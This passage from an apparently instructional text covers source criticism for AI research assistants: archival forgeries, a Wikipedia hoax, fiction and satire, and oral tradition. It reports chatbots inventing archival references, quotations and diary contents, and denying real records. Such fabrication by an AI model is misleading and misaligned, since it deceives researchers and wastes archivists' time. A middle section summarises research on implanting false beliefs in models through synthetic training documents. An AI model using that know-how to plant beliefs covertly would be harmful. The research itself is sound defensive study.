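An archive identifies each record by a reference, often called a shelfmark. In the UK National Archives reference FO 371/26145, FO stands for the Foreign Office, 371 for a series of its papers and 26145 for one file or volume in that series. Archivists usually describe a file in a line or two rather than listing every sheet. An assistant that finds FO 371/26145 in the catalogue has therefore confirmed that the file exists, but not that it contains a particular letter or that the letter is genuine or true.

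A document's *chain of custody* is the part of its provenance that shows who has held it between its author and its present reader. A letter that went straight from a ministry's registry to a national archive has a short chain in which every holder is known. If a letter surfaced at an auction in 1990, there is a gap in its chain before the sale, and anybody could have written it during that gap. Catalogues often name the person or body that handed the papers over. Earlier holders may be recorded on paper in the archive's own files, so the assistant needs to suggest that the user write to the archive and ask.

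A digitised copy adds more steps between the author and the reader. Somebody chose the document, photographed it, perhaps used software to turn the image into text, and put the result on a website. Langlois and Seignobos warn that a reader who trusts a corrupt text will blame the author for the copyist's mistakes, and the same applies when software turns £400 into £4,000. Owens and Padilla advise asking whether a copy is good enough for the purpose. An ugly black-and-white scan of *Hamlet* from old microfilm is fine for reading the words, but researchers who studied the dirt that readers' fingers left in the margins needed high-quality colour images.

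An assistant that judges a document by the website hosting it can also miss which edition it is. For *The Presence of Absence*, Waddington (2026) asked ChatGPT about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938. In one session, ChatGPT offered a link to what it called a scholarly resource. The link led to the Internet Archive, a large digital library, and its address gave no hint that the file was a neo-Nazi edition with a preface honouring the publisher as a martyr.

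### Forged papers in genuine files

A document can have a perfect shelfmark, sit in a respectable archive and still be forged. Sometime between 2000 and 2005, somebody slipped forged papers into files at the UK National Archives, according to The Irish Times' *Writer based books on forged national archive files*. The papers supported several claims, including that the Duke of Windsor leaked secrets to help Hitler and that British agents murdered the SS chief Heinrich Himmler on Churchill's orders. The historian Martin Allen cited them in three books, published in 2000, 2003 and 2005.

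*Investigation into Forged Documents discovered amongst Authentic Public Records* is the National Archives' own catalogue entry on the affair. It records that in October 2004 an eminent historian of the Second World War wrote to express doubts, and that staff made a limited examination without reaching a firm conclusion. In June 2005 Ben Fenton of the *Daily Telegraph* raised doubts about papers in the Himmler book. The newspaper paid a private laboratory to test five of them, and all five were forgeries. Government laboratories found 24 more forgeries. The entry names 12 files that had held tested papers. It also lists six papers from two other files that the archive judged likely to be forgeries because of their formatting, dating and style.

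Physical evidence proved that the documents were forged. A laser printer had produced letterheads on correspondence dated 1945, according to a Reuters report in History News Network's *UK police find Himmler/Churchill archive forgeries*. All 29 forgeries came from four typewriters, according to a *Financial Times* extract in History News Network's *Martin Allen*. Allen said "I think I have been set up", according to Taipei Times' *Himmler assassination documents faked* (2005). Prosecutors decided in 2006 not to take the case to court, and no court has established who was responsible. A spokeswoman for the archive declined to speculate about who had planted the papers, the Daily Herald reported.

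In early 2005, an assistant with only a search tool would have found little wrong with the documents. The references were real, the files were genuine, and the papers sat in a national archive, where any reader could order them. A transcription would have removed the features that exposed the forgeries. But the assistant could have noticed that the documents had not been seen before and that one author's books depended on them. Langlois and Seignobos treat it as a warning sign when nobody quotes a medieval charter before the seventeenth century. Fenton similarly said that the claims in the books had no support elsewhere.

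When only one person has seen a document, that is a reason to wait but doesn't prove forgery, because every real discovery begins that way. The lack of any mention in other government files would also have been weak evidence of forgery, since officials who order a murder have good reason not to write much down. An assistant in 2005 should have attributed the Himmler claim to Allen and the documents he cited, and noted that no other historian had confirmed it.

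The archive removed the forgeries in 2007 and put them in a new series, RW 4. A reader who follows one of Allen's footnotes today will find a real file that no longer contains the letter. The catalogue records the correction under a different reference. An assistant that looks up an archival citation should therefore search the whole catalogue for the number, along with words such as "forged" and "withdrawn", even if it finds the file.

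### A silver mine that never existed

The Chinese novelist Yifan was researching a book when he found a Chinese Wikipedia article about a silver mine at Kashin, in Russia. According to the article, peasants discovered the mine in 1344, and at its peak it employed 40,000 slaves and freedmen (ZME Science, 2022). Hundreds of related articles covered the period's battles, aristocrats and engineers. Kashin is a real town, but it never had a great silver mine. A user called Zhemao had made up the history, using four puppet accounts that she ran as if they belonged to other people. In an apology, she described herself as a housewife with a high school degree, according to Literary Hub's *A Chinese Borges wrote millions of words of fake Russian history*.

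The articles lasted for years because they cited sources on medieval Russia that few editors of the Chinese edition could check. According to Sixth Tone, Yifan became suspicious because the Russian versions of the articles were shorter than the Chinese ones or didn't exist, and because a footnote on medieval mining methods referred to an academic paper on automated mining in the twenty-first century.

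An AI research assistant could have made both checks in minutes, since large language models can read both Russian and Chinese, but it would have had to open the footnote, not just notice that there was one. The internal questions also give reason to doubt the mine. Nobody can see 40,000 workers at once, so someone must have counted or guessed, and Langlois and Seignobos would ask who it was and what they counted from. The mine's absence from the Russian articles was also telling, because a mine of that size would have mattered to anyone writing about the medieval principality of Tver, and Russian authors were in the best position to know about it.

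### Archival references that chatbots invent

Zhemao's hoax took years of work, but a chatbot can make up an archival reference in seconds. Many historians of war and relief work use the archives of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). In December 2025, the ICRC's *Important notice* warned that chatbots were generating made-up catalogue numbers, document descriptions and even platforms, such as an "International Humanitarian Digital Repository".

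Vergano reported that month, in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some of these contain invented citations. Sarah Falls, who heads the library's work with researchers, says it's "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist" than to do the same for a published work. Librarians find ghost references to papers by looking up the volume and page where the article should be, but an unpublished letter might be in an unsorted box or another building.

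The warnings continued in May 2026, when Library Learning Space (2026) took up the ICRC's concern. *Archivists in the Loop* (Courtney, Farrell and Johnston, 2026) reports that thirty practitioners, scholars and technologists met in Michigan in June to discuss how AI is affecting archival reference work.

A small test in Sand (2026), *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, suggests that chatbots can sometimes report a lack of sources. This contradicts one claim in the ICRC's notice, that these tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. Sand, a historian of Japan, asked three chatbots what Setsuko S. had written in her diary about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces took in 1944. The diary is real. Setsuko wrote it as a 16-year-old schoolgirl in the Japanese countryside, and her family printed it privately in 2019, but it isn't online. DeepSeek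 answered that it knew of no verifiable sources about such a diary. Gemini Pro described Setsuko as a typist working on Saipan, and ChatGPT supplied false quotations. When Sand asked for sources, both fabricated more material.

Gemini's version of the diary opened with "Now begins our cave life". Sand traced the phrase to an unidentified Japanese soldier's diary that popular accounts of the Battle of Saipan often quote. A search for the sentence would therefore have found it on genuine web pages, and a careless assistant could have taken that as confirmation. An assistant has to check the whole claim, including whose diary it was.

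Chatbots also deny the existence of real records. In one of Waddington's sessions, ChatGPT pointed to a mention of *Der Giftpilz* in the diary of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, which Waddington then found. In a later session, it denied that Goebbels had ever mentioned the book. A chatbot's denial from memory is as unreliable as its assertion. These are single trials by individual historians, so they show that such errors can happen but not how often.

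### A rule for records that nobody can open

An AI research assistant will find many references whose cited pages it can't read. To treat them consistently, it can rate each one by how much of the source it could access, and limit the report's claims accordingly.

| Level of access | What it means | What the report may claim |
|---|---|---|
| Not found | The assistant searched named catalogues and publications and found no trace of the record | Nothing about the content; the reference is at most a lead, and the report lists where the assistant looked |
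| Found in a catalogue | An entry confirms that the file or volume exists | That the file exists and how the archive describes it |
| Quoted by someone who saw it | A named person has read the record and gives its words | That this person reports these words |
| Read | The assistant or the user has read the passage itself, in the original, an image or a transcription | What the record states, subject to the internal questions |

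A reference starts at the level "not found" and changes level only when someone gains better access to the document, not when the reference is repeated. Langlois and Seignobos forbid historians to turn a conjecture into a certainty when they return to it, because an idea can feel established just from being thought about for long enough. Something similar can happen in systems that pass notes from one component to another. For example, a searcher might note that a file on Himmler exists, a researcher might shorten this to "file on Himmler's death", and the final report might cite the file as proof of murder. Keeping the level next to the reference in every note should make such errors less likely, although no experiment has tested this proposal.

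An assistant that has read only Sand's article should class Setsuko's diary as "quoted by someone who saw it". A report can use the quotation with an attribution, because Sand is a named specialist who translated the passage from a printed edition. The cave diary that Gemini attributed to Setsuko is "not found". The Himmler papers were forgeries, but in early 2005 they too were "quoted by someone who saw it", and anyone who ordered the files would have moved them up to "read". The levels measure only access to a document, so the assistant should grade the certainty of a claim later, after it has asked all the other questions.

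The level "quoted by someone who saw it" covers sources of widely varying reliability. A scholar who prints a photograph of the page, gives the full reference and has no stake in the result is a much better witness than a family historian with a letter that nobody else is allowed to see. The assistant should ask how the person got access to the document and whether anyone else has quoted the same passage.

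A search can also fail for innocent reasons. According to the ICRC's notice, the citation may be incomplete or another institution may hold the document, and a failed search doesn't mean that the archive is hiding something. Records that an archive holds and lists may also be temporarily unavailable. ICRC's *Digitization of archives* reports that whole series are leaving the reading room so that a contractor can scan them, though some remain available on microfilm. When a point matters, the user can send the archivist the full reference and explain where it came from. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers whether AI supplied a reference and to limit the time its staff spend on verification, so it's considerate to check the online catalogue first.

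### Records that never went online

A rule that depends on access could penalise regions and languages whose records nobody has digitised. Owens and Padilla observe that libraries, archives and museums have generally digitised only "a sliver" of their holdings, and that copyright has led many American institutions to concentrate on material from before 1923. An assistant that treated a failed search as evidence against a record would in effect trust records less if they came from countries with poorly funded archives.

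The likelihood ratio shows how much a failed search ought to count. Suppose that a book cites a court record, and the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the record exists. (These figures are invented.) If it exists and comes from Manchester, a search might find it 60% of the time. If it exists and comes from a rural district in Chad, a search might find it 2% of the time. A record that doesn't exist will never turn up, so the ratio for a failed search is:

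likelihood ratio = (1 − chance of finding the record if it exists) ÷ 1

This gives 0.4 for Manchester and 0.98 for Chad. After the failed search, the chance that the record exists falls from 50% to about 29% in Manchester, but only to about 49% in Chad. Where little is online, failing to find a record is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, so an assistant that applies the rule properly will barely change its opinion of the Chadian record. The origin of the reference matters far more. If a chatbot produced it from memory, the starting chance might be 10% instead of 50% for either country.

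Langlois and Seignobos accept an argument from silence only if the author set out to record every case of a kind and knew of them all, or if the fact was so striking that the author couldn't have left it out. A complete parish register with no entry for a baptism meets the first condition. A web search never meets it, because search engines aren't built to index every record of a kind, such as every court record in Chad.

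Some gaps occur because models omit information they could supply. In June 2025 Waddington asked four leading models about effective forest management, and all four left out Indigenous practices, which mainstream environmental research covers at length. When Waddington challenged them, they supplied the missing material immediately. Waddington blames training data that is mostly Western and English-language. The test covers a single topic and can't separate that cause from a habit of giving the conventional answer, but in either case the models could have supplied the information without anyone digitising more documents. An assistant can reduce such gaps by considering what a specialist from the region would expect to see and by searching in the languages spoken there.

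The objection is still partly right, because only a record that somebody has read can support a conclusion about its contents. Reports will therefore contain more firm statements about Manchester than about rural Chad, even if the assistant treats every failed search fairly. Relaxing the standard for poorly digitised places would be a bad remedy because it would let in claims like the Kashin mine, which survived because few readers could check its sources. It is better to look for people who have access to the records. A local historian who quotes a district register has seen it, and a report can use the quotation on the same terms as one from a professor at Georgetown. Such records can also settle questions about distant places, as Japanese accounts of a 1700 tsunami did for a North American earthquake. If the assistant finds nobody who has seen the records, the report should name the catalogues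 and languages it searched, so that a reader who knows of a better place to look can look there.

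## Recognising fiction, satire and hoaxes, and deciding what they can support

A novel passes external criticism easily. Gaskell did write *Mary Barton*, copies of the 1848 edition survive, and anyone can read the text online. The usual questions about honesty don't quite fit, because Gaskell described a mill fire that never happened without claiming to report facts. The assistant therefore has to find out whether an author was stating facts at all, which the author may have told readers only once, on a title page.

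### Signs that an author was inventing

"The Bowmen", a short story by the Welsh writer Arthur Machen, shows how weak the usual signs of fiction can be. British soldiers retreating from the Belgian town of Mons face an overwhelming German attack. One of them says aloud a Latin motto about St George that he remembers from the plates of a London vegetarian restaurant. The ghosts of the archers of Agincourt then appear and kill thousands of Germans without leaving a wound. The London *Evening News* printed the story on 29 September 1914, about five weeks after the real battle, and many readers believed it.

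An assistant should first check where the piece was published. A story on a fan-fiction site is almost certainly invented, but the *Evening News* printed both fact and fiction, and Machen also wrote factual articles for it. The assistant should then check whether the piece was labelled as fiction. The issue containing Machen's story ran another writer's piece under the heading "Our Short Story", but Machen's had no such heading. The author's other work was a better guide, since Machen was known for tales of the supernatural, though it is only suggestive because novelists also write honest reports.

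Impossible details help identify fiction only if the reader agrees that they are impossible. Some of the story's first readers thought saints might well intervene in battles. An assistant that relies heavily on impossibility as a sign will also reject true accounts of strange events. Details that nobody could have known, such as the private thoughts of a man who died alone, are often more useful. Machen avoided this giveaway by adding "he says" when he described the soldier's sensations, as a reporter would, and he gave wartime censorship as the reason for not naming the place.

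The remaining test is whether the event is missing from records that should mention it. If thousands of Germans had suddenly died, there would have been traces in casualty lists and regimental diaries, and somebody could have named the soldier or his unit. This is the best test left for a careful hoax, because hoaxers imitate the form of factual work, whether they are inventing a silver mine or a disease such as bixonimania.

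Satire can seem plausible for a page at a time. In *A Modest Proposal*, Swift first calculates that 120,000 children are born to poor Irish parents each year. A snippet containing that calculation looks like part of a pamphlet on population. The proposal to eat the children comes only later. Swift's real opinions appear near the end, in a list of sensible reforms, such as taxing absentee landlords, that the narrator refuses to discuss. An assistant needs to read a suspected satire to the end and find out what it was attacking.

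The table sets out which signs survive when a passage reaches the assistant without its surroundings. The entries are practical judgements, not measurements.

| Sign | In a snippet | In a full repost on another site | How to recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venue | Visible only if the title or address names it | Usually lost | Search for a distinctive sentence to find the first publication |
| Label | Usually lost | Often lost | Look the work up in a library catalogue |
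| Author's other work | Lost unless the snippet names the author | Available if the repost kept the name | Search for the author |
| Impossible details | Visible only if the snippet includes them | Visible | Open the full text |
| The turn that reveals a satire | Usually lost | Visible | Read to the end |
| Absence from other records | Unaffected | Unaffected | Search for independent records of the event |

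A fiction label can be lost even within one website. Machen reprinted the story in *The Angels of Mons* (1915), which is available on Project Gutenberg, a free online library. The book's catalogue page gives its subject as "World War, 1914-1918 -- Fiction", but the header of the plain text file gives the title, author, dates and language, but no subject. In the introduction, Machen explains the story's origin and calls it "pure invention", though a passage cut from the story itself would not include those words. Even when a label survives, models may still repeat the claims, as they did in the SMeL Test with documents plainly marked as fan fiction.

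### How training loses the label

Models also absorb fiction in training, before they search for anything. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) reports that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. The first GPT model learned from a collection of about 7,000 novels.

During training, a model predicts the next word of a text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to make the correct word more likely. A sentence in a novel changes the weights in the same way as a sentence in a newspaper. The words "a novel" may appear only once in a book, and developers often cut long books into pieces, so most pieces won't contain them. A model is less likely to mistake famous fiction for fact, because reviews and encyclopaedias repeatedly describe it as fiction. For a forgotten story, the training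 data may contain only the story itself.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models learn facts from invented material that looks ordinary. They had GPT-4o describe made-up events in the style of news articles, social media feeds, encyclopaedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. They then trained several open models further, with these documents making up 5% of the examples. The models became better at answering questions about the events, and improved least when trained on a bare list of the invented facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues caution that some of the gain may come from learning what their invented data generally looks like. Still, a model may learn a hoax well if people retell it in many styles.

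Putting a warning on each document works badly as a remedy. Slocum, Minder and colleagues tried several warnings in *Believe It or Not* (2025). One described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", and another listed which parts were false. These disclaimers weakened the models' belief only when the claims were outrageous. Telling the model to pretend the information was true did prevent the training from implanting the belief. Mayne and colleagues (2026) found that much stronger warnings before and after each document also failed, and named this failure Negation Neglect.

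In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tentatively attributes this to the warning containing far fewer words than the document. The model can lower its prediction error much more by learning the story than by learning that the story is false. A model that reads the same warning during a task has no trouble following it.

### A module that edits the training signal

Penman's solution changes what the model learns from the documents without changing the documents themselves. In tests on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ordinary training on documents annotated as fiction produced a model that identified the claims as fictional about 9% of the time. Training with Penman's module, called Goggles, raised this to about 91% without any annotations.

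The method builds on a common way of training a model cheaply, known as LoRA. It leaves the original weights, W₀, unchanged and trains two small matrices, A and B, alongside them. If x is the signal entering one part of the model, the output of that part is:

output = W₀x + BAx

For each document, the computer calculates a gradient, which indicates how to change A and B so that the document's words become more likely. The module adds a correction, r:

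gradient used = gradient from the document + r

A small network calculates r at each word from the incoming signal, the gradient, and what A and B already contribute. The network runs only during training. The finished model has the usual structure, but the numbers in A and B differ from those that ordinary training would have produced.

The network has to learn which corrections to make. Penman first gave Qwen3-8B, the teacher, a prompt stating that a claim was fictional, and stored its answers to questions about the claim. A second copy, the student, then trained through the module on documents asserting the claim, without the prompt. The outer training procedure compared the probabilities that the student and teacher gave to each word of the answers, and adjusted the module to reduce the difference. It also adjusted the module so that the student would match the original model on unrelated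 questions, because the student might otherwise have learned to call everything fictional. The module trained on about 40,000 generated documents covering some 4,000 subjects, plus four existing sets of false documents.

Penman then fixed the module and tested it on new subjects. The table shows how often the resulting models treated the claims as false.

| Subject of the documents | Ordinary training, no label | Ordinary training, labelled as fiction | Module, no label |
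|---|---|---|---|
| Singer Ed Sheeran winning the 2024 Olympic 100 metres | 22% | 22% | 94% |
| A made-up dentist in Portland | 30% | 0% | 76% |
| 24 made-up novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% |
| 50 made-up entities from 50 fields | 7% | 12% | 94% |

The labels did not visibly help on the first three subjects and helped very little on the fourth. The module's results in the table average about 88%, slightly below the headline figure. A second version, which taught models to attribute the claims to a safety test by Redwood Research, scored between 90% and 99%. Neither version measurably lowered scores on two general tests of knowledge and truthfulness.

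Penman tested the module only on this model and with LoRA. The module also stopped working when the later training used a lower learning rate (smaller steps) than the module had trained with. A more basic limit is that somebody has to decide which documents are fiction before switching the module on. A developer could do that for a library's shelf of novels, but a story printed in a newspaper without a heading would probably pass as news.

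### Famous fiction, invented names and everything between

A model that knows Hogwarts is fictional may know nothing about a minor character in a forgotten novel. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) studied a partly comparable case. They wanted to make a model treat any false fact in its prompt as something it already knew, mainly for use in safety tests. The original Qwen3-8B did this for only 9% of simple questions, and training it on documents about 10,000 other false facts raised the rate to 86%. When the original model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source.

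To see whether such training had damaged the model's general sense of what is real, they gave it a name, asked whether it was real or fictional, and started the answer with "It is". They then read off the probability that the next word would be "real" rather than "fictional". Their measure is:

separation = average probability of "real" for real names − average probability of "real" for fictional names

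A score of 1 means the model distinguishes real names from fictional ones perfectly, and 0 means it can't tell them apart. One set paired 24 famous fictional names, such as Hogwarts and Gotham, with real names of the same type. The other paired 24 newly invented names, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, with real ones.

| Model | Names | "Real" for real names | "Real" for fictional names | Separation |
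|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Famous fiction | 0.994 | 0.002 | 0.992 |
| Original | Newly invented | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Trained on one false fact | Famous fiction | 0.988 | 0.063 | 0.925 |
| Trained on one false fact | Newly invented | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | Famous fiction | 0.994 | 0.009 | 0.985 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | Newly invented | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

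The original model did nearly as well on invented names as on famous ones. Almost all of the small drop came from the model treating real things as doubtful. Many real names in the second set are less familiar, such as the fossa, a Madagascan mammal, and the English town of Ravenglass, so this may be another case of a model treating a source as less reliable because it is obscure.

The results are more worrying for models that were each trained on about 10,000 documents asserting a single false fact. On average, these models gave names unrelated to that fact a 34% chance of being real. They still recognised most famous fiction, so a model can pass a test about Sherlock Holmes even after its judgement of unfamiliar names has become much worse.

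Neither set includes little-known fiction, such as the characters of a minor Victorian novel. These may be harder to recognise as fictional than orrenite, which sounds invented. Roland and So summarise the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher's argument that a name in a realistic novel seems to refer to a particular person but indicates a type, by hinting at region, class and family. Nothing about the name John Barton, the heroine's father in *Mary Barton*, suggests that he is fictional. An assistant should look such a person up in a census or a study of the novel rather than rely on whether the name sounds real.

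Unfamiliar fiction also affects how models judge true statements. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, put 100 fictional statements before a question about a real fact. Some used known fiction, such as the undersea city of Bikini Bottom, and others used made-up words. Across 21 open models, the statements with made-up words generally disrupted judgments more. In many of these tests, models stopped endorsing over half of the true statements they had previously accepted. The prompts were artificial, but the results are a reason to keep obscure stories out of the notes an assistant uses to check facts.

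### The Angels of Mons

People soon claimed to have witnessed the events in Machen's story. The editors of two occult magazines, *Light* and the *Occult Review*, wrote to ask for his sources, and he told them he had none. Parish magazines then reprinted it, and a priest who wanted to issue it as a pamphlet insisted that the main facts must be true. By the summer of 1915, clergymen across Britain were preaching about angels who had saved the army at Mons.

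If soldiers spoke of such visions at the time, some letter, diary or newspaper from before 29 September 1914 might mention them. An assistant can test this by dating each account from the earliest surviving text that contains it, rather than from any date given in the account. *The Heavenly Bowmen* (McClure, 2000) reproduces many of the texts with their dates.

| Account | Earliest dated text | Problem |
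|---|---|---|
| A strange cloud hid the British | *Light*, 24 April 1915 | The unnamed officer who told it had come to read the magazine's article on Machen's story |
| St George and archers led a charge | *The Universe*, 30 April 1915 | The newspaper could not name anyone involved |
| A troop of angels stopped the German cavalry | A Clifton parish magazine, May 1915 | Miss Marrable, the supposed source, wrote on 28 May that she did not know who the officers were |
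| An angel with a flaming sword faced the Germans | A book by Brigadier-General John Charteris, 1931 | The entry bears the date 5 September 1914 |

Charteris's entry is the only evidence that would date the rumour before the story. McClure relied on it, noting that the wartime letters in the book were "apparently in their original form". But in the Liddell Hart Centre for Military Archives' catalogue, *Brig Gen John Charteris (1877-1946)*, the archivist explains that the book drew on summaries of the letters, which Charteris's wife probably made after the war and often edited heavily. The 1,255 original letters, telegrams and postcards survive, and those from September 1914 are catalogued as items 45 to 67, so an assistant could direct a user to those 23 items. The folklorist David Clarke has since examined the originals and reported that they don't mention the story at that date.

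*Bowmen and Angels* (Clarke, 2011) finds no account of a vision published as fact until April 1915, six months after the story. One soldier's sworn testimony that he had seen the angels turned out to be a hoax. A nurse, Phyllis Campbell, said she had treated men who saw them, but that the army had forbidden the men to speak. Nobody could check that explanation, and the evidence she promised would come after the war has not appeared.

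Some other accounts record how the story reached the witness. A correspondent of *Light* described a friend who had read "The Bowmen" in the newspaper and then met a wounded private. She asked him, "Oh, did you see the vision, and hear the shout?" and he said he had seen the vision. Another woman told a soldier about the cloud and then asked whether it was true. Both answers are weak evidence, because each woman had supplied the story before the soldier replied.

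The date matters so much because it can change the likelihood ratio. Take the claim that soldiers spoke of visions during the retreat, and suppose (with invented figures) that if they did, such accounts had a 90% chance of appearing in the press of 1915. If they didn't, the popular story might still have produced those accounts 75% of the time, so the ratio is only 1.2. A letter describing such visions, postmarked before the story appeared, might have a 20% chance of surviving if soldiers spoke of them and a 1% chance of existing if they didn't, which gives a ratio of 20.

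The dates don't prove that every later account came from Machen. McClure points out that the angel version has no archers, no motto and no prayer to St George, and finds Machen's claim to have started everything far-fetched at times. Machen guessed that his phrase "a long line of shapes, with a shining about them" was the link, since people think of shining, helpful spirits as angels. But he also admitted drawing on Kipling and on very old tales of heavenly armies, which other people knew too. A few named soldiers did come forward, but they described phantom horsemen, not angels or archers, and may have been hallucinating after days without sleep. A report can fairly say that no reliably dated account of visions at Mons is known from before Machen's story, and that the story probably inspired most of the later ones.

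An assistant can easily take the wrong date from a catalogue. The Great War Archive's *Press cutting detailing 'Angel of Mons' story* (2024) describes a genuine wartime cutting from an army chaplain's scrapbook found in a skip. The entry gives the dates of the battle (23 August 1914) and of the file's posting (2024), but not the cutting's publication date, which is the one that matters for the test. The cutting quotes the Clifton magazine, so it can't be earlier than May 1915. Reputable institutions also make small mistakes. The Australian War Memorial's *Angel of Mons* gives the correct date for Machen's story but wrongly names the newspaper as the *Evening Post*.

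### What fiction can support

"The Bowmen" is still evidence that by September 1914 a Londoner could imagine St George's archers rescuing the army, and that a popular newspaper would print the idea. Twelve days earlier, Machen had published a piece in the same paper that called on King Arthur. The sold-out parish magazine is better evidence of what the public wanted to read, because many people chose to buy it.

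The main argument for using novels as historical evidence is that they record things officials rarely wrote down, such as jokes, meals and how people addressed their servants. An author writing about their own time also had to satisfy readers who knew the setting. W. R. Greg, who came from a family of mill owners, complained in an 1849 review that *Mary Barton* was unfair to employers. Historians can learn from such complaints which parts of a novel's picture were disputed. Gallagher's view of characters also supports this use. If a character stands for a type of person, readers may learn something about mill hands in general from a novel that describes no real one.

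The case against starts from the author's freedom to choose what happens. Another literary scholar, James Phelan, emphasises that readers know someone invented the characters and events for a purpose. A novelist may include a mill fire to set up a rescue, and a fictional strike may resemble strikes in other novels more than any in Manchester. Gaskell was a minister's wife writing about people poorer than herself. Novelists also prefer unusual lives to typical ones, so counting strikes or fires in fiction can't show how common they were. Aydelotte valued the novels of the 1840s as evidence of opinion, but distrusted histories that quoted novels to describe social conditions.

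These arguments are compatible if the assistant applies a different standard to each kind of claim. The rules below follow from these arguments, but nobody has tested the rules on AI research assistants.

| Claim | What one work of fiction can establish | What else the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|
| Language | That a word or phrase was in written use by the date of the edition | Other texts, to show that it was common or that people said it aloud |
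| Customs | That the author portrays a custom | A non-fiction source from the same time and place, before the report states it as fact |
| Attitudes | How the author presents a group or an issue | Several authors, or reviews, letters and sales, before attributing the attitude to the public |
| What was thinkable | That at least one person had the idea by that date | Nothing more for that claim; separate evidence that anyone believed it |
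| Target of a satire | That the author seems to be mocking a practice or opinion | A separate source showing that the practice or opinion existed |
| Events and people | Nothing; the work is only a lead | A record made independently of the work |

The language rule applies only to the author's own time. Machen's soldiers joke about Sidney Street, the scene of a famous London gun battle in 1911, and the joke is good evidence that readers in 1914 would understand the phrase. His medieval archers shout in French. When a colleague objected, Machen answered that he had found the words picturesque, and that most of the real archers came from Gwent and would have called on Welsh saints.

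Customs described in fiction need the most judgement. The restaurant in "The Bowmen" serves cutlets of lentils and nuts "that pretended to be steak". Machen had little reason to invent the food, and the joke depends on readers recognising it, so imitation meat was probably familiar in London by 1914. A restaurant guide or an advertisement from the period could confirm that. Machen had more reason to invent the plates with St George and his Latin motto, because the plot depends on them. Before treating the plates as real, an assistant would need to find one, or a diner's mention of them from before the story came out.

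## Weighing folklore and oral tradition

A folk tale usually has no single author who could say it was made up, as Machen did when editors wrote to him about the archers, and the person telling it may believe every word. The version an AI research assistant reads also differs from the spoken one, because somebody had to listen, choose what to write down and often translate it. Some of these tales nevertheless preserve real events. People on the Pacific coast of North America were describing a great earthquake and flood more than a century before geologists worked out that they had happened.

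### How traditions form and change

In *Oral Tradition as History* (1985), the historian Jan Vansina, who worked in Central Africa, gave an influential account of how people pass on such stories. Vansina defines an *oral tradition* as a spoken message that has outlived the generation it came from. People's accounts of their own lifetimes are oral history, which is a different kind of evidence.

An oral tradition may begin with an eyewitness account, a rumour, a dream or a guess about how an odd-looking rock got there. An eyewitness who turns an experience into a story leaves out whatever seems dull and adds explanations for what happened. Other witnesses can dispute the story while they are alive. Once those witnesses have died, people keep telling the story mainly if it still matters to them, for example because it shows who owns a fishing ground, and they tend to change the parts that no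 longer suit them.

How much a tradition changes depends partly on its form. A song or prayer that people learn by heart can keep its wording, sometimes including words the singers no longer understand. A narrative may keep only its plot, because the teller recomposes it for each audience. Stories of two floods can merge into one, and a famous chief can be credited with the deeds of an obscure one. Vansina noticed that communities often know a good deal about the last few generations and about their origins, but little about the time between. He called this the floating gap, because it moves forward in time as generations die. An event in the gap may be forgotten or survive as an undated origin story.

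Vansina's earlier work stressed the chain of tellers through which a story passed. For most narratives nobody can reconstruct that chain, because people hear a story from several others and blend the versions. If two villages tell the same story, one may therefore have got it from the other. In 1973 the historian David Henige showed that people on the Fante coast of Ghana had also taken parts of their traditions from print, a process he called feedback.

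These habits suggest six questions. The table applies them to a story about Pachena Bay, on Vancouver Island, in which the land shakes at night and a wave then destroys a village. The details come from *Dating the 1700 Cascadia Earthquake* (Ludwin, Dennis and colleagues, 2005).

| Question | Answer for the Pachena Bay story |
|---|---|
| Who told it? | Chief Louis Nookmis, aged 84, who had it from his grandfather's father, born about 1800 |
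| Who wrote it down? | A 1991 book printed a slightly garbled translation of a recording; the Huu-ay-aht First Nation, his own people, later began a new one |
| When? | 1964 |
| How many tellings lie between? | Nobody knows; the story spans about seven generations |
| Could the recorder have supplied the content? | Not the idea of a great local earthquake, which scientists then thought impossible; but an Alaskan earthquake had sent a tsunami to Vancouver Island that same year |
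| Could an outside record contradict it? | Yes; digging at the village site could show that no wave reached it |

The answer about the recorder is the least reassuring. Nookmis told the story after the Alaskan earthquake, and a recent disaster can prompt an old memory or alter it. Generations are also easy to miscount. The article describes Robert Dennis, a co-author, once as Nookmis's grandson and once as his great-grandson.

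### The Cascadia earthquake of 1700

The Cascadia subduction zone is a fault off the Pacific coast, from Vancouver Island to northern California, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides beneath another. It has produced no sizable earthquake since Europeans settled the region, and geologists at first assumed it couldn't produce a great one.

Oral tradition can suggest where to look before anybody knows the answer, as a story from the Makah people of Washington did. In the version James Swan published in 1870, the sea drains out of Neah Bay for four days, then rises until it covers everything but the mountaintops. Thomas Heaton and Parke Snavely suggested in 1985 that this described a tsunami. McMillan and Hutchinson (2002), in *When the Mountain Dwarfs Danced*, note that Heaton and Snavely thought the height and duration greatly exaggerated. The four days may be a convention, because four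 was a ritual number along that coast.

Geologists then found groves of dead cedars standing in tidal marshes, where the ground had suddenly dropped and let in salt water. Radiocarbon dating narrowed the earthquake's date to between 1695 and 1710, according to the University of Washington's *Tree ring study enables researchers to link massive American earthquake to Japanese tsunami* (1997). That range led Japanese scientists to look again at puzzling records of their own.

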